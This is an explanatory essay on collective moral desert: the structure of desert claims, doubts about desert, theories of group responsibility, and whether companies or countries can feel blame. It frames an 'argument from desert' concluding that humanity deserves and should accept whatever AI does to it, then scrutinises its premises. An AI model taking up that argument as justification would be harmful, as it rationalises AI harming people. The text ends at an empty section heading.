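# Collective moral desert: whether groups can deserve what happens to them, and what this means for humanity and AI

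## What it means to deserve something

Collective moral desert is the idea that a group of people can deserve good or bad outcomes because of what the group is or has done. The group may be a nation, a people, a company or the whole human species. For example, someone might think that a country deserved to lose a war it started, or that humanity deserves to die out because of how it treats other animals. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), the view is that humanity deserves whatever advanced AI brings and should accept it. "Desert" here is the noun form of "deserve" and is stressed on the second syllable, as in "just deserts".

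Philosophers have written far more about what individuals deserve than about what groups deserve. Their work on individuals provides the vocabulary and many of the arguments for discussing groups, including arguments that nobody deserves anything.

### The parts of a desert claim

A desert claim has three parts: a deserver, a thing deserved, and a fact about the deserver that makes the thing deserved. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose essay "Justice and Personal Desert" shaped the modern discussion, called that fact the desert base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of a student who deserves a high grade for excellent work in a course. The student is the deserver, the grade is the thing deserved, and the quality of the work is the desert base. An earlier entry in the encyclopedia, *Desert* (2002), holds that a person who cannot name all three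 parts is misusing the concept. Anyone who claims that Hans deserves praise, for example, should be able to explain what Hans did.

The thing deserved may be bad. A very weak paper deserves an F, and a cruel crime deserves a harsh penalty. Philosophers call this negative desert.

A claim about what someone deserves can also include a source, meaning whoever should provide it. An elderly professor, for example, may deserve respect from a class of unruly students in particular. Not every claim includes a source. A person who has had years of bad luck may deserve some good luck, though no one in particular owes it to them. The source can matter a good deal with penalties. A thief who deserves to be fined by a court does not therefore deserve to have a neighbour collect the fine.

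Feinberg also separated basic from derived desert. On his view, people primarily deserve attitudes, such as approval or disapproval. They deserve treatment only because it is a fitting way to express those attitudes. An F, for example, expresses serious disapproval of a paper. So showing that someone deserves disapproval does not by itself show that a particular harm is the right way to express it.

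### Entitlement, liability and worth

Desert differs from entitlement, which is a claim that comes from the rules of an institution. Suppose a wealthy man has two grandchildren. One is rich and vicious and never treated him with respect, while the other is poor, virtuous and always caring. He leaves his whole fortune to the vicious one. Under the law of wills, the vicious grandchild is entitled to the money but does not deserve it. The virtuous grandchild may deserve at least some of it, despite having no legal claim to it.

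Desert does not always take priority when it conflicts with entitlement. Babcock, in an essay on Feinberg's influence, describes a footrace in which the fastest runner is injured halfway. That runner may have deserved to win, but the trophy belongs to whoever crossed the line first, and on Babcock's reading of Feinberg, justice requires the organisers to give it to that person.

A person can be liable to a cost or harm without deserving it, because liability means only that imposing it would not wrong them. If a dog gets out through a gate that its owner carelessly left open and injures a passer-by, the owner may have to pay the medical bill whether or not they deserve to suffer. Caruso and Pereboom argue in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* that civil liability in general does not depend on desert, since the injured person's rights and a weak kind of responsibility for a negligent act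 are together enough to justify compensation. Self-defence is another example. A victim may use force against an attacker only while it is needed to stop the attack, but whatever the attacker deserves for the attack, they still deserve after it is over.

People also use "deserve" for things that are worth keeping. Feinberg allowed that objects and places can deserve things, and it sounds natural to say that a beautiful ancient city deserves preservation or that a ruined ecosystem deserves restoration. The speaker means that the city's value is a reason to look after it, not that the city has earned anything. Feit and Kershnar (2004), in *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, keep such cases separate by reserving moral desert for morally responsible agents, which excludes a musical score and a spitting cobra. Schmidtz (2008), in *How to Deserve*, disagrees, arguing that the word means the same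 thing for a painting as for a person and that only the stakes differ.

The two kinds of claim need different evidence, whoever is right about the word "deserve". A species could be worth preserving because of what it is, whatever its record, but a claim that it deserves a penalty needs evidence of what it has done.

### Which facts can be desert bases

Philosophers have proposed three general conditions that a fact must meet before it can be a desert base.

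The aboutness principle is the least controversial. A person can deserve something only because of a fact about that person. The fact that 3 is prime, for example, makes nobody deserving. But the principle rules out less than it seems to. If punishing a certain innocent man would deter other people from crime, that is a fact about him, yet he plainly does not deserve the punishment.

Under the responsibility principle, people can deserve something only because of facts they are responsible for. The innocent man is not responsible for the fact that his punishment would be useful, so he does not deserve it on that basis. Similarly, a student who copied a paper from the internet is not responsible for its quality, so the student does not deserve the grade.

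The philosopher Fred Feldman offered a counterexample to the principle that people can deserve something only on the basis of what they are responsible for. If a restaurant negligently serves spoiled food and its customers fall ill, they deserve compensation for the harm, although they were in no way responsible for it. Similarly, an insulted person deserves an apology, and a sick child deserves care. These cases show that the principle is false as a rule about all desert. But in each of them an innocent person deserves something good. None of them involves someone deserving a penalty for something they were not responsible for, so the principle remains plausible for negative desert, where it matters most for claims against whole groups.

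Under the temporality principle, the deserver must have the desert base by the time they begin to deserve. This would explain what is wrong with "pre-punishment", or punishing people for crimes they have not yet committed. A technical difficulty is that a future criminal already has the property of being someone who will later commit a crime.

Schmidtz raises a more practical objection, arguing that people can come to deserve an opportunity by using it well. In one example, two students receive scholarships through a clerical error, and neither has done anything to earn one. The first works hard. The second spends the year at parties and is expelled for cheating. It seems that the first student deserved the scholarship and the second did not, because of what each did after receiving it. The example is persuasive about opportunities, but it doesn't support the idea that someone can deserve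 a punishment before committing the offence.

### What follows when someone deserves something

Some philosophers think it is good when people get what they deserve. They have tried to state this view in numbers, and the details of how they do so affect what it implies about harm.

Suppose Smith deserves 10 units of welfare and Jones deserves 20. As things stand Smith has 0 and Jones has 100. Someone can raise either of them by 10 units. A first theory multiplies the welfare each person has by the welfare they deserve and adds up the results. A second theory looks at fit. It takes each person's welfare and subtracts the distance between what they have and what they deserve:

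contribution = welfare − |deserved welfare − welfare|

| Option | Total if desert multiplies welfare | Total if fit counts |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2000 | 10 |
| Raise Smith from 0 to 10 | 2100 | 30 |
| Raise Jones from 100 to 110 | 2200 | 10 |

The first theory favours Jones, who already has five times what he deserves. The second favours Smith, which is the sensible answer.

Someone might deserve −10, a life with more bad than good. On the multiplying theory, they contribute 100 at a welfare of −10 and 200 at −20, so suffering more than they deserve counts as a further gain, which is hard to believe. On the fit formula, they contribute −10 whether their welfare is −10, 0 or 10, so lowering it to the level they deserve improves nothing.

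Shelly Kagan's *The Geometry of Desert* (2012), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the fullest work on the subject, defends a harsher view. Kagan holds that the best outcome is the one in which people get exactly what they deserve, so getting more than they deserve is a defect, as is getting less. If someone deserves to fare badly, too much welfare is worse than too little by the same amount. Harming a wrongdoer can therefore make things better, but only as far as desert is concerned. Kagan leaves open how to combine desert with other values, such as the badness of pain.

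The other view is that someone has a duty to give people what they deserve. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can derive this duty from the value just described. Philosophers who reject talk of the total value of a world can still accept the duty directly. They may treat it as what W. D. Ross called a prima facie duty, one that holds unless another consideration outweighs it.

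A duty about desert may be positive or negative. A positive duty requires a person to ensure that others get what they deserve. A negative duty only forbids widening the gap between what people deserve and what they get. Someone who accepts only the negative duty has no obligation to seek out wrongdoers to punish.

On either view, other considerations can outweigh desert. Feinberg wrote that a person's desert of something is always a reason to give it to them, "but not always a conclusive reason".

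### Doubts about desert

Many philosophers doubt that desert should carry much weight, and some deny that it exists. The political philosopher John Rawls wrote in 1971 that "no one deserves his place in the distribution of natural endowments". He added that even the character that lets a person make an effort depends largely on fortunate family and social circumstances for which the person can claim no credit.

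Other writers have built a general argument from this passage, though Rawls may not have intended it. They argue that genes, upbringing and environment determine everything people do and are, and that nobody is responsible for those causes. The responsibility principle then implies that no one deserves anything.

Schmidtz replies that the argument sets an impossible standard. People think the Grand Canyon deserves its reputation without requiring that it first deserved the geology that produced it. In the same way, a person who worked hard can deserve credit for the work without having deserved the capacity to work. On this account, luck rules out desert only when a person has contributed nothing else. Schmidtz accepts that this does not refute the sceptic, who can still reject desert altogether. The canyon comparison also works better for praise than for penalties, since people don't think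 objects can deserve to suffer.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit believed "very strongly" that no one could ever deserve to suffer. Nayfeld (2019), in *Faut-il mériter de souffrir pour être puni*, explains that Parfit thought people can deserve gratitude, congratulation and blame. To deserve suffering, though, they would have to be the first cause of their own characters, which Parfit thought impossible. Nayfeld objects that if determinism, the view that earlier causes make every event inevitable, rules out deserved suffering, it should also rule out deserved gratitude and blame. This is a good objection, but a reader could respond by giving up deserved blame too.

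Caruso and Pereboom reject basic desert, meaning desert that does not depend on any further benefit, such as deterring crime. They think human beings never have the control over their actions that basic desert requires. They would keep the forward-looking parts of moral practice, such as reforming wrongdoers and repairing relationships.

Philosophers still debate basic desert. Piovarchy (2025), in *Responsibility and Desert*, reviews Michael McKenna's book of the same name, which defends it. McKenna argues that the world is better when a blameworthy person receives fitting blame or punishment, much as a life is better for including grief for the dead. He has in mind a limited kind of punishment, which aims to make the wrongdoer feel guilt. Piovarchy judges that the argument shows basic desert to be plausible but does not conclusively refute the sceptics. Wu (2022), in *Desert*, takes the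 middle position that some people can be more deserving than others even if no one deserves to suffer.

If the sceptics are right that no one can deserve to suffer, then no group, including humanity, can deserve to suffer either. Billions of people who each deserve no harm deserve no harm in total. A group also acts through its members, so it is hard to see how it could have a kind of freedom that all of them lack. Reasons for harm that do not depend on desert, such as deterrence or defence, would still apply, and on Parfit's view blame could still be justified.

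### The argument from desert

Suppose, then, that the sceptics are wrong and that some wrongdoers do deserve harm. A person might go on to claim that humanity is one of them. Some people reach this thought from the damage humans have done to animals and the natural world. Others start from the recklessness of building a dangerous technology, or from the hope that a better kind of mind will take over. The argument from desert sets out the reasoning in four premises:

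1. Humanity is the kind of thing that can deserve. It is more than a collection such as everyone born in May, which has no way of deciding anything.
2. Humanity's conduct makes it deserve harm.
3. It is permissible to make humanity's members bear that harm.
4. Those who deserve something must accept it, even from an AI.

The conclusion is that humanity should accept what AI does to it, because it deserves it.

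## Which groups can be blamed or credited

If people deserve penalties only for what they are responsible for, the same should hold for groups. So the argument from desert depends on which groups, if any, can be blamed or credited.

"The bank deserved its fine" can mean two things. It may be about summed desert, which is the total or average of what the people in the bank each deserve. Or it may be about corporate desert, which belongs to the bank itself, over and above what its people deserve. Anyone who thinks individuals deserve things can accept summed desert. Corporate desert is more controversial because it requires collective responsibility, meaning blame or credit that belongs to a group as a group and not only to its members individually.

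### The individualist case

Individualists hold that only individual people can be morally responsible. The Welsh philosopher H. D. Lewis defended this view in *Collective Responsibility* (1948), calling group responsibility a "barbarous" notion. Lewis argued that if people literally shared responsibility for one another's acts, everyone would deserve the same praise and blame, and no one's conduct could be morally better or worse than anyone else's.

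Lewis's main example is a burglary that might involve a habitual thief, a reluctant novice, an acquaintance who supplies information because of a grudge against the victim, someone who covers the escape, and a dealer who sells the goods. Lewis thought it was loose talk to say that they all share responsibility for the crime, since each is guilty only of their own part: "It is not one crime that we have but many." Lewis treated credit the same way. Someone with no ear for music may be proud of a gifted brother but gains no musical merit from him.

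Lewis accepted that authorities sometimes have to penalise whole groups. A teacher who cannot find the culprits may punish the entire class, and the victims of a war may need reparations from the aggressor, although some of the burden will fall on infants. Lewis saw these as practical measures that do not make the innocent guilty. On German war guilt, Lewis wanted people to ask what anyone could reasonably have expected of the average citizen under a ruthless government, instead of looking at Germany's record as a nation.

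This is a strong argument against passing guilt from one member of a group to another. But the group itself could still be guilty even if some of its members are innocent. Lewis quickly dismissed this idea because he considered "society" and its "structure" abstractions. A company, however, can own ships, sign contracts and go to court, so the claim that it is an abstraction in the same sense would need more argument.

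Twenty years later, David Cooper argued in *Collective Responsibility* (1968) that some blame does belong to groups. In his example, a schoolmaster who says that the Third Form is responsible for his grey hair may just mean Johnny, Mike, Charlie and a few others. But people often blame a group when they could not name the individuals. Cooper argued that even a list of names would not mean the same thing as the group's name, because a club or a nation can stay the same while its members change.

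In his reply to Cooper, *Collective Responsibility*, Downie (1969) agreed that a group can be responsible in a sense that cannot be analysed into the responsibility of its members, but he denied that this is moral responsibility. He thought that someone is morally responsible only if they made a morally faulty decision, and that only individuals make such decisions. Narveson (2002), in *Collective Responsibility*, argues more simply that individuals are the basic bearers of responsibility "because that is all there are", and that each should receive blame or reward in proportion to their contribution.

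The American philosopher Kirk Ludwig has developed individualism in the most detail. Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, starts from ordinary sentences such as "We lifted a bench." This can mean that each person lifted a bench alone, or that everyone contributed to lifting one bench. On the second reading there are several lifters and one lifting, but the group is not an additional lifter. Ludwig explains institutions the same way. When the US Supreme Court ruled against segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, each justice contributed by voting in a procedure that produces a ruling.

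Ludwig combines this account of action with what he calls the factor model of responsibility. On this model, when a group is called morally responsible, all of the responsibility belongs to its members. That responsibility need not be divided among them, since Ludwig thinks each man in a gang that beats someone to death is fully responsible for the death.

Ludwig's direct argument for the factor model is practical. A group changes its behaviour only if its members change theirs, so blaming a group would be pointless if its blame had no bearing on what its members ought to do. But a group's blame could affect what its members ought to do even if the factor model is false. For example, a safety director who joins a company the year after a fatal accident is not to blame for it, but the company's guilt could still give the director a duty to change how the company works. Ludwig's case therefore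 depends more on his other claim, that individual action explains everything groups do, so there is no need to posit group agents.

### Groups with their own way of deciding

In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, had very poor safety standards, but the law found no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, takes this example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. It illustrates a responsibility gap, in which the members' blame adds up to less than the harm seems to call for.

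List warns that a gap does not prove that the company was to blame. An unforeseeable flow of pedestrians in a town centre might cause a stampede that injures people, even though the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. Nobody would be responsible, just as with an earthquake. An individualist can say the same of the ferry disaster, if no individual did anything wrong. To answer this, defenders of group responsibility have to show how the ferry company differs from the pedestrians.

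In 1984, the American philosopher Peter French distinguished aggregates from conglomerates. An aggregate, on his account, is merely a collection of people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* gives the examples of a crowd that forms at a car accident and the veterans of the Korean War. A conglomerate is an organised body, such as a corporation or a university, whose identity is more than a list of its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), French thought conglomerates suitable for blame because they have procedures for choosing a course of action on rational grounds, enforce stricter standards of conduct on their members than people face elsewhere, and have defined roles that give individuals certain powers.

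French also pointed out that some things, such as disbanding or passing an amendment, can be done only by groups. In *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, the American philosopher Marion Smiley replies that "being to blame" is a different kind of description, because it can apply to one person. Deborah Tollefsen takes the anger and resentment that people feel towards companies and governments as evidence that groups are moral agents. Smiley objects that these feelings could be mistaken, or that people could really be angry with the members.

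The line between the two kinds of group also isn't sharp. In *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood*, Pfeiffer argues that aggregates and conglomerates differ at most in degree and that some aggregates show signs of moral personhood. For instance, a street protest with stewards and an agreed route is more organised than a bus queue but less organised than a trade union. The queue and the union still differ, but French's test is less useful for groups in between.

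List and Pettit give a more exact account in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent in general terms and then ask whether a group can meet the definition. An agent has beliefs of some kind about how things are and goals for how they should be, and it acts on its surroundings in line with both. A group agent is an organised group that does this as a group. The definition is undemanding, since even a thermostat arguably meets it, so being an agent is not enough for moral responsibility. List sets out three further conditions, which build on those in the book:

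- Moral agency: the group can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and these judgements can guide what it does.
- Relevant information: the group has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- Free choice: the group has the freedom and control that its choices require.

A company could meet the moral agency condition by having procedures for judging whether its plans are permissible and for acting on the answer. The information condition is easier to meet, because a company can find out what its products do to people at least as well as any individual can. A company could also meet the free choice condition. If its board discussed a safer plan and rejected it, that suggests the company could have acted otherwise. List thinks that a group can meet all three conditions without being conscious.

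A company too disorganised to form moral judgements would fail these conditions, and so would not be to blame for the harm it causes. To address this problem, List proposes that the law require powerful companies to show that they have suitable procedures before they can get a licence. Under this rule, if the ferry operator lacked them, it should not have been allowed to run a ferry service.

Some critics reject the first step, saying that talk of a group's beliefs is only a figure of speech. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton wrote that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws just means that all or most industrial workers are. List allows that Quinton may be right about the working class but thinks that firms and states are different. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its aims and its beliefs about the market, and scholars of international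 relations often explain a state's behaviour in a similar way. List argues that if science cannot explain a firm's behaviour without treating it as an agent, there is some reason to believe it is one. An individualist will reply that science can do without this assumption, because a detailed enough account of what each person did would explain the same events.

### Three judges and one verdict

The best-known evidence that a group's judgements can differ from its members' comes from courts. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in 1986. In a simple version, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for breaking a contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant did what it forbade.

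Judge 1 thinks the contract was valid and the defendant broke it, and so finds the defendant liable. Judge 2 thinks the contract was valid but the defendant kept to it. Judge 3 thinks the defendant did what the document forbade, but the document was not a valid contract.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant do what it forbade? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
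| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The majority positions contradict each other even though each judge is consistent. Two of the three judges accept that there was a contract, and two accept that the defendant did what it forbade. Under the law, those two findings make the defendant liable, yet two of the three judges reject liability.

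The same judges with the same opinions can therefore reach either verdict, depending on how the court counts votes. The defendant wins if they vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on the two underlying questions and derive the verdict from the answers, a method called the premise-based procedure.

List gives a more extreme version with three questions: whether the defendant did the act, whether the contract prohibited it, and whether the contract was valid. Each of the three judges answers no to a different question and yes to the other two. Every judge therefore rejects liability. But each question gets a two-to-one majority for yes, so a court that uses the premise-based procedure finds the defendant liable.

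The problem also arises outside courts. List reports that a democratic group cannot always follow the majority on every one of several logically connected questions and still reach consistent judgements. Quinton's account therefore doesn't fit such groups, because "The court holds that the defendant is liable" may be true even when no judge believes the defendant is liable.

Suppose the verdict is unjust and ruins the defendant. If only people who supported the verdict can be to blame for it, then nobody is to blame in List's version, and there is a responsibility gap. Defenders of group agents find the example important because of this gap.

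An individualist has a good reply, however. On Ludwig's account, the judges brought about the ruling together by voting, and they knew how the court would combine their votes. Judges can be to blame for answering one of the underlying questions carelessly, or for adopting a bad procedure, even if they disagreed with the result. List acknowledges that people may be to blame for an outcome they did not vote for, since those who abstain for tactical reasons do not escape responsibility. And if every judge took proper care, an individualist can say that the bad verdict was an accident, like the stampede.

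A difference between a group's result and its members' opinions doesn't by itself show that the group is an agent. If three teachers give an essay 50, 60 and 85, the average is 65, a mark that none of them chose, but the average isn't an agent. A court has more in common with an agent, because it acts on its judgements, relies on them in later cases and can revise them. Whether it can also be to blame depends on whether it meets the conditions for moral responsibility, of which control is the most disputed.

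### Whether a group controls what it does

Everything a company does depends on what some person does. A director signs a plan, for example, and an engineer carries it out. This makes it hard to see what control is left for the company.

List compares the company to a person. A person's actions depend on the brain and the muscles, but the person performs them, not the visual cortex. List argues that a group's actions likewise depend on its members without being its members' actions. The comparison is imperfect because employees have their own intentions and brain parts do not. List replies that this difference does not matter, because even if an agent took over the work of one part of someone's brain, the whole person would still be the one acting.

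List and Pettit add that control can exist at two levels at once. They distinguish a "programming" cause from an "implementing" cause. Suppose a delivery firm sets timetables that its drivers can meet only by speeding. The timetable is the programming cause, because it makes it very likely that some driver will speed, whoever is on shift. The driver who presses the accelerator is the implementing cause. On this view, both the firm and the driver have some control over what happens.

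List and Pettit say that control is no more mysterious in groups than in individuals, so they need not explain what it is. Smiley, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, thinks this leaves the main question open, because anyone who wants to justify blaming groups must explain what group control involves and show that it is possible. The demand is reasonable, but it applies to individualists too. If they blame individuals without a full theory of control, they need to identify something that individuals have and groups lack.

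Two other philosophers have tried to explain what group control is. Kendy Hess argued in 2014 that companies and other collectives have free will when they act from their own "actional springs" and respond to reasons through their own mechanisms. For example, a car maker might recall a model when tests reveal a fault, using a procedure that works no matter who holds the relevant jobs. Kenneth Silver argued in 2022 that a group has control if it is sensitive to its reasons and they can move it to act, and that there is no need to prove the group has a mind. The encyclopedia entry calls this approach promising.

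Smiley is more sceptical in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*. Intentions are mental states, and companies, clubs and nations do not appear to have minds. Smiley also thinks that members cannot pass their moral agency to a group, because that agency consists in willing and cannot be separated from the person who wills. Smiley concludes that groups cannot act or intend in the way the usual idea of moral responsibility requires.

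Smiley does not, however, conclude that no group is ever to blame. On the usual view of responsibility, which she calls Kantian after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, agents deserve blame because of what they freely willed, whatever their society's practices of blame. One alternative is an Aristotelian view, on which responsibility depends on whether someone meets the community's standards for blame, such as not having acted under compulsion. Smiley proposes asking whether a group can produce bad things and take blame for them, rather than whether it can form intentions.

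Kenneth Shockley gives the energy company Enron as an example of a group that could be blamed, because its norms sustained a climate of secrecy that shaped what employees did. Neta Crawford discusses armies whose weapons or rules of engagement lead soldiers to kill innocent people. She thinks such an army can deserve punishment, by which she means forcing it to apologise, make amends and change.

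This approach gives only limited support to the argument from desert. The Kantian idea that Smiley sets aside is close to the basic desert that Caruso and Pereboom reject. Without that idea, the approach can still justify reforming or dismantling an institution that causes harm, but another argument is needed to show that the institution, or anyone in it, deserves to suffer.

### Bystanders, mobs and peoples

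Most people belong to groups that have no board or voting procedure. In 1970 the American philosopher Virginia Held asked whether even a random collection of strangers could be morally responsible. In one of her cases, three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building, with a badly bleeding leg that needs a tourniquet. They cannot agree on what to do first or how to organise themselves, so they do nothing. Held concluded that they were at fault for failing to turn themselves into a group that could act.

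The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the man needed one sensible person to take charge, so the fault lies with the individuals. This seems right about the tourniquet, which one person could have tied. It is less convincing in another kind of case Held discusses, where strangers watch an attack that none of them could stop alone. Even then, an individualist can say each stranger should have called on the others to help.

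Held treated organised and unorganised groups differently. She thought that if a random collection of people is to blame, it seems to follow that each member is to blame. If an organised group is to blame, she thought, nothing follows about any particular member, because a description of the group has to include its method of deciding. The bystander cases therefore support summed desert but do not show that a crowd has corporate desert.

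The argument for blaming bystanders also depends on their situation. Stanley Bates pointed out that Held's strangers are more connected than the word "random" suggests, since they face the same problem and can talk to one another. The philosopher Violetta Igneski holds that people have a duty as a group to prevent a harm when they know, or should know, that they can prevent it. Both points apply more easily to three people on a pavement than to a population of billions.

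Mobs differ from bystanders because they do harm. Larry May, another American philosopher, argues that a mob can be collectively responsible when some of its members directly cause harm and others help them or fail to stop them. He thinks the members of a group can come to have the same intention because of how they relate to one another, before any of them has reflected on it. For example, one person throws a stone, and others then feel able to throw theirs. But he says only that people can treat such intentions "as if" they were collective, which is weaker than saying the mob has a mind or a will. An individualist could accept nearly all of this and still describe a mob as many people influencing one another.

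The philosopher Margaret Gilbert requires more than influence but less than a formal constitution. On her theory, a group intends to do something when its members "are jointly committed to intending as a body" to do it. Two friends who agree to rob a shop meet this condition, but two strangers who happen to rob it on the same night do not. Smiley objects that a shared commitment still leaves separate minds. It may explain why each friend shares responsibility, but it doesn't create a single agent that could itself be blamed.

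Knudsen (2023), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, argues that the leading theories cover only one type of responsible group, the "fully-formed" group, whose capacities mirror those of a rational person. But people also feel anger and resentment towards what Knudsen calls aberrant groups, which lack one or more of those capacities. Knudsen takes this as a sign that responsible groups are more diverse than the theories allow. On this view, many loosely organised groups could be responsible, but the argument has the same problem as Tollefsen's, because widespread resentment may still have the wrong target.

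The theories give different answers about four common kinds of group. The table shows when each would allow blame.

| View | Company | State | Ethnic group | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualists such as Lewis and Ludwig | Members only | Members only | Members only | Members only |
| French | Yes, as an organised body | Yes, as an organised body | No, too little organisation | No |
| List and Pettit | Yes, if it meets their conditions | Yes, if it meets their conditions | No, unless it is a group agent | No |
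| Held | Yes | Yes | Only if its members could have organised to prevent a harm | Yes, for failing to organise, but the blame passes to each member |
| May | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, because of shared attitudes | Yes, if members cause, assist or fail to stop harm |
| Gilbert | Yes, if its members have a joint commitment | Yes, if its members have a joint commitment | Only with a joint commitment | Only with a joint commitment |

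Ethnic groups are the most contested case. May and the philosopher Marilyn Friedman argue that a group such as white Americans can sometimes be responsible for oppression, because racist attitudes do serious harm only when many people in a community hold them. Howard McGary adds that members of a privileged group may support and benefit one another without thinking of themselves as a group. French does not go this far, because he thinks such groups are not organised enough to have moral agency of their own.

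Evidence that people in an ethnic group hold racist attitudes or benefit from a harm does not establish that the whole group is to blame. People who hold racist attitudes may be at fault for them, but others in the same group may reject those attitudes. The political philosopher Janna Thompson points out that benefiting from a harm is different from causing it. A party or militia that claims to act for an ethnic group may well be a group agent and be to blame for what it does. But its decisions are not those of the people it claims to represent, most of whom may never have joined it.

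## Whether a group itself can suffer or benefit

A group can be to blame for something and still be unable to receive what it deserves. If a deserved punishment has to hurt, someone has to feel it, and companies and countries may not feel anything. The same problem applies to deserved rewards if they have to please the recipient.

The oil company BP is a real example. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Shoemaker (2019) recalls in *Blameworthy but Unblamable* that people in New Orleans were furious with BP but struggled to find a target for their anger. Many boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold them years earlier, so the boycott hurt their independent owners.

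BP could feel anyone's anger only if it had phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there was something it is like to be BP. There is something it is like to be a person with toothache, but presumably not to be a bowl of soup.

### Blame and remorse

Shoemaker accepts that a company can act wrongly in its own right, but he thinks that people who angrily blame a wrongdoer are demanding remorse, and that no company can feel it. He describes remorse as the pain of seeing what one did from the victim's point of view. Psychologists have found that sincere remorse predicts forgiveness far better than anything else a wrongdoer does. A company can apologise and pay compensation, but if there is no remorse behind the apology, the victims lose their main reason to forgive.

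Some philosophers reply that blame is a form of protest, so the person blamed does not need to take it seriously. An enslaved person can rightly blame a slaveholder who only finds the blame amusing. Shoemaker grants that some blame works this way. But he points out that people also protest without blaming, as when someone holds a vigil outside a prison before an execution, so he doubts protest is all there is to blame.

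Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, uses this worry to argue that groups cannot have one kind of responsibility, accountability. The argument is that only something with a mind can be accountable, that anything with a mind must be capable of phenomenal consciousness, and that groups are not capable of it. To be accountable in this sense is to be a suitable target for the anger people feel when someone slights them, which Baddorf thinks aims to make offenders feel what their victims felt.

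Baddorf denies that companies can have the kind of responsibility that would make sense of wanting them to suffer. But he allows that a company can have a bad character that people rightly disdain, and can make bad judgements that people rightly criticise. He also thinks that legal and social sanctions against companies can be appropriate.

The best-known reply to this sort of argument is that a company does not need feelings if it has something that serves the same function. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, imagine a chemical manufacturer, Acme. A competitor publishes evidence that Acme's new production line has polluted a river. Acme's board votes to accept responsibility. The company reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and begins an expensive assessment of the damage.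 All this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation was false. Björnsson and Hess conclude that Acme itself has a state morally equivalent to guilt.

Björnsson and Hess also address the objection that guilt has to be painful. When Acme adopts new values, these conflict with its old habits and commitments, causing disruption that the company wants to avoid. They think this disruption can satisfy the demand for retribution as well as pain can.

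Baddorf answers with the example of a gym teacher who shames students for playing badly. The embarrassment makes them notice their mistakes, apologise to their teammates and try harder. It serves the functions that Björnsson and Hess assign to guilt, though the students have done nothing morally wrong. So an internal state that serves those functions may still lack what angry people want from a wrongdoer.

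Björnsson and Hess make a good case that a company can respond to blame in the right way. Their claim that disruption can substitute for pain is less convincing as an account of deserved punishment. Suppose two companies pollute the same river equally badly, and one reforms smoothly while the other has years of infighting. The second goes through far more disruption because it is run less well, even though it did nothing worse.

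Groups with no procedure for making decisions, such as a family that owes someone an apology, might feel remorse in another way. In *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, Knudsen (2025) argues that the members of such a group can jointly sympathise with the victim and judge their own conduct, in a way that differs from each of them doing so alone. If he is right, the group can be accountable without having a mind of its own, though any pain involved is still felt by its members.

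### Whether a country could be conscious

Nearly everyone in this debate assumes that groups are not conscious. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel challenges that assumption in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). He starts from materialism, the view that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. Materialists usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and they tend to accept that intelligent aliens could be conscious even if their bodies were very different from ours.

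Schwitzgebel then describes two alien species. One has a brain spread across a thousand detachable limbs, which keep exchanging signals when it sends them across the sea. The other looks like a woolly mammoth, but its head and hump contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Both species hold conversations and enjoy art. A materialist who thinks they are conscious accepts that a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and that those parts can be animals.

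The United States, he argues, has the same features that make materialists think brains are special. It responds to threats, monitors itself through bodies such as the Census Bureau, and tells other countries its positions. Its people also exchange a great deal of information. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with around 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion in total. The country has about 300 million people, and a human eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. If one in 300 of those cells is carrying information from other people at a given time, that also makes 100 trillion connections.

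David Chalmers suggested an objection to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it: the United States may owe its abilities mostly to individual Americans and only slightly to how they are connected. It would then be like a giant robot steered by two people chatting in its head, which few would call conscious. This seems a promising way to distinguish countries from brains, since a neuron can do very little by itself while a person can do a great deal. Kammerer argued in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) that materialists can avoid Schwitzgebel's conclusion. In his reply, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel objected that Kammerer's principle looks ad hoc and might not exclude every existing group.

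In a 2012 post about a draft of the paper, Schwitzgebel left open whether readers should accept that the United States is conscious or reject materialism instead.

Even if Schwitzgebel is right, it would be hard to punish a country by making it suffer. He says that defenders of his view need not claim to know what enforcing an embargo feels like to a country, if it feels like anything. Nobody would know whether losing a war hurts it either. He adds that humanity as a whole may differ from the United States, because it does less as a unit. Baddorf points out that a group that could feel pain would have interests of its own, which would be a reason not to hurt it.

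### What people say about companies' feelings

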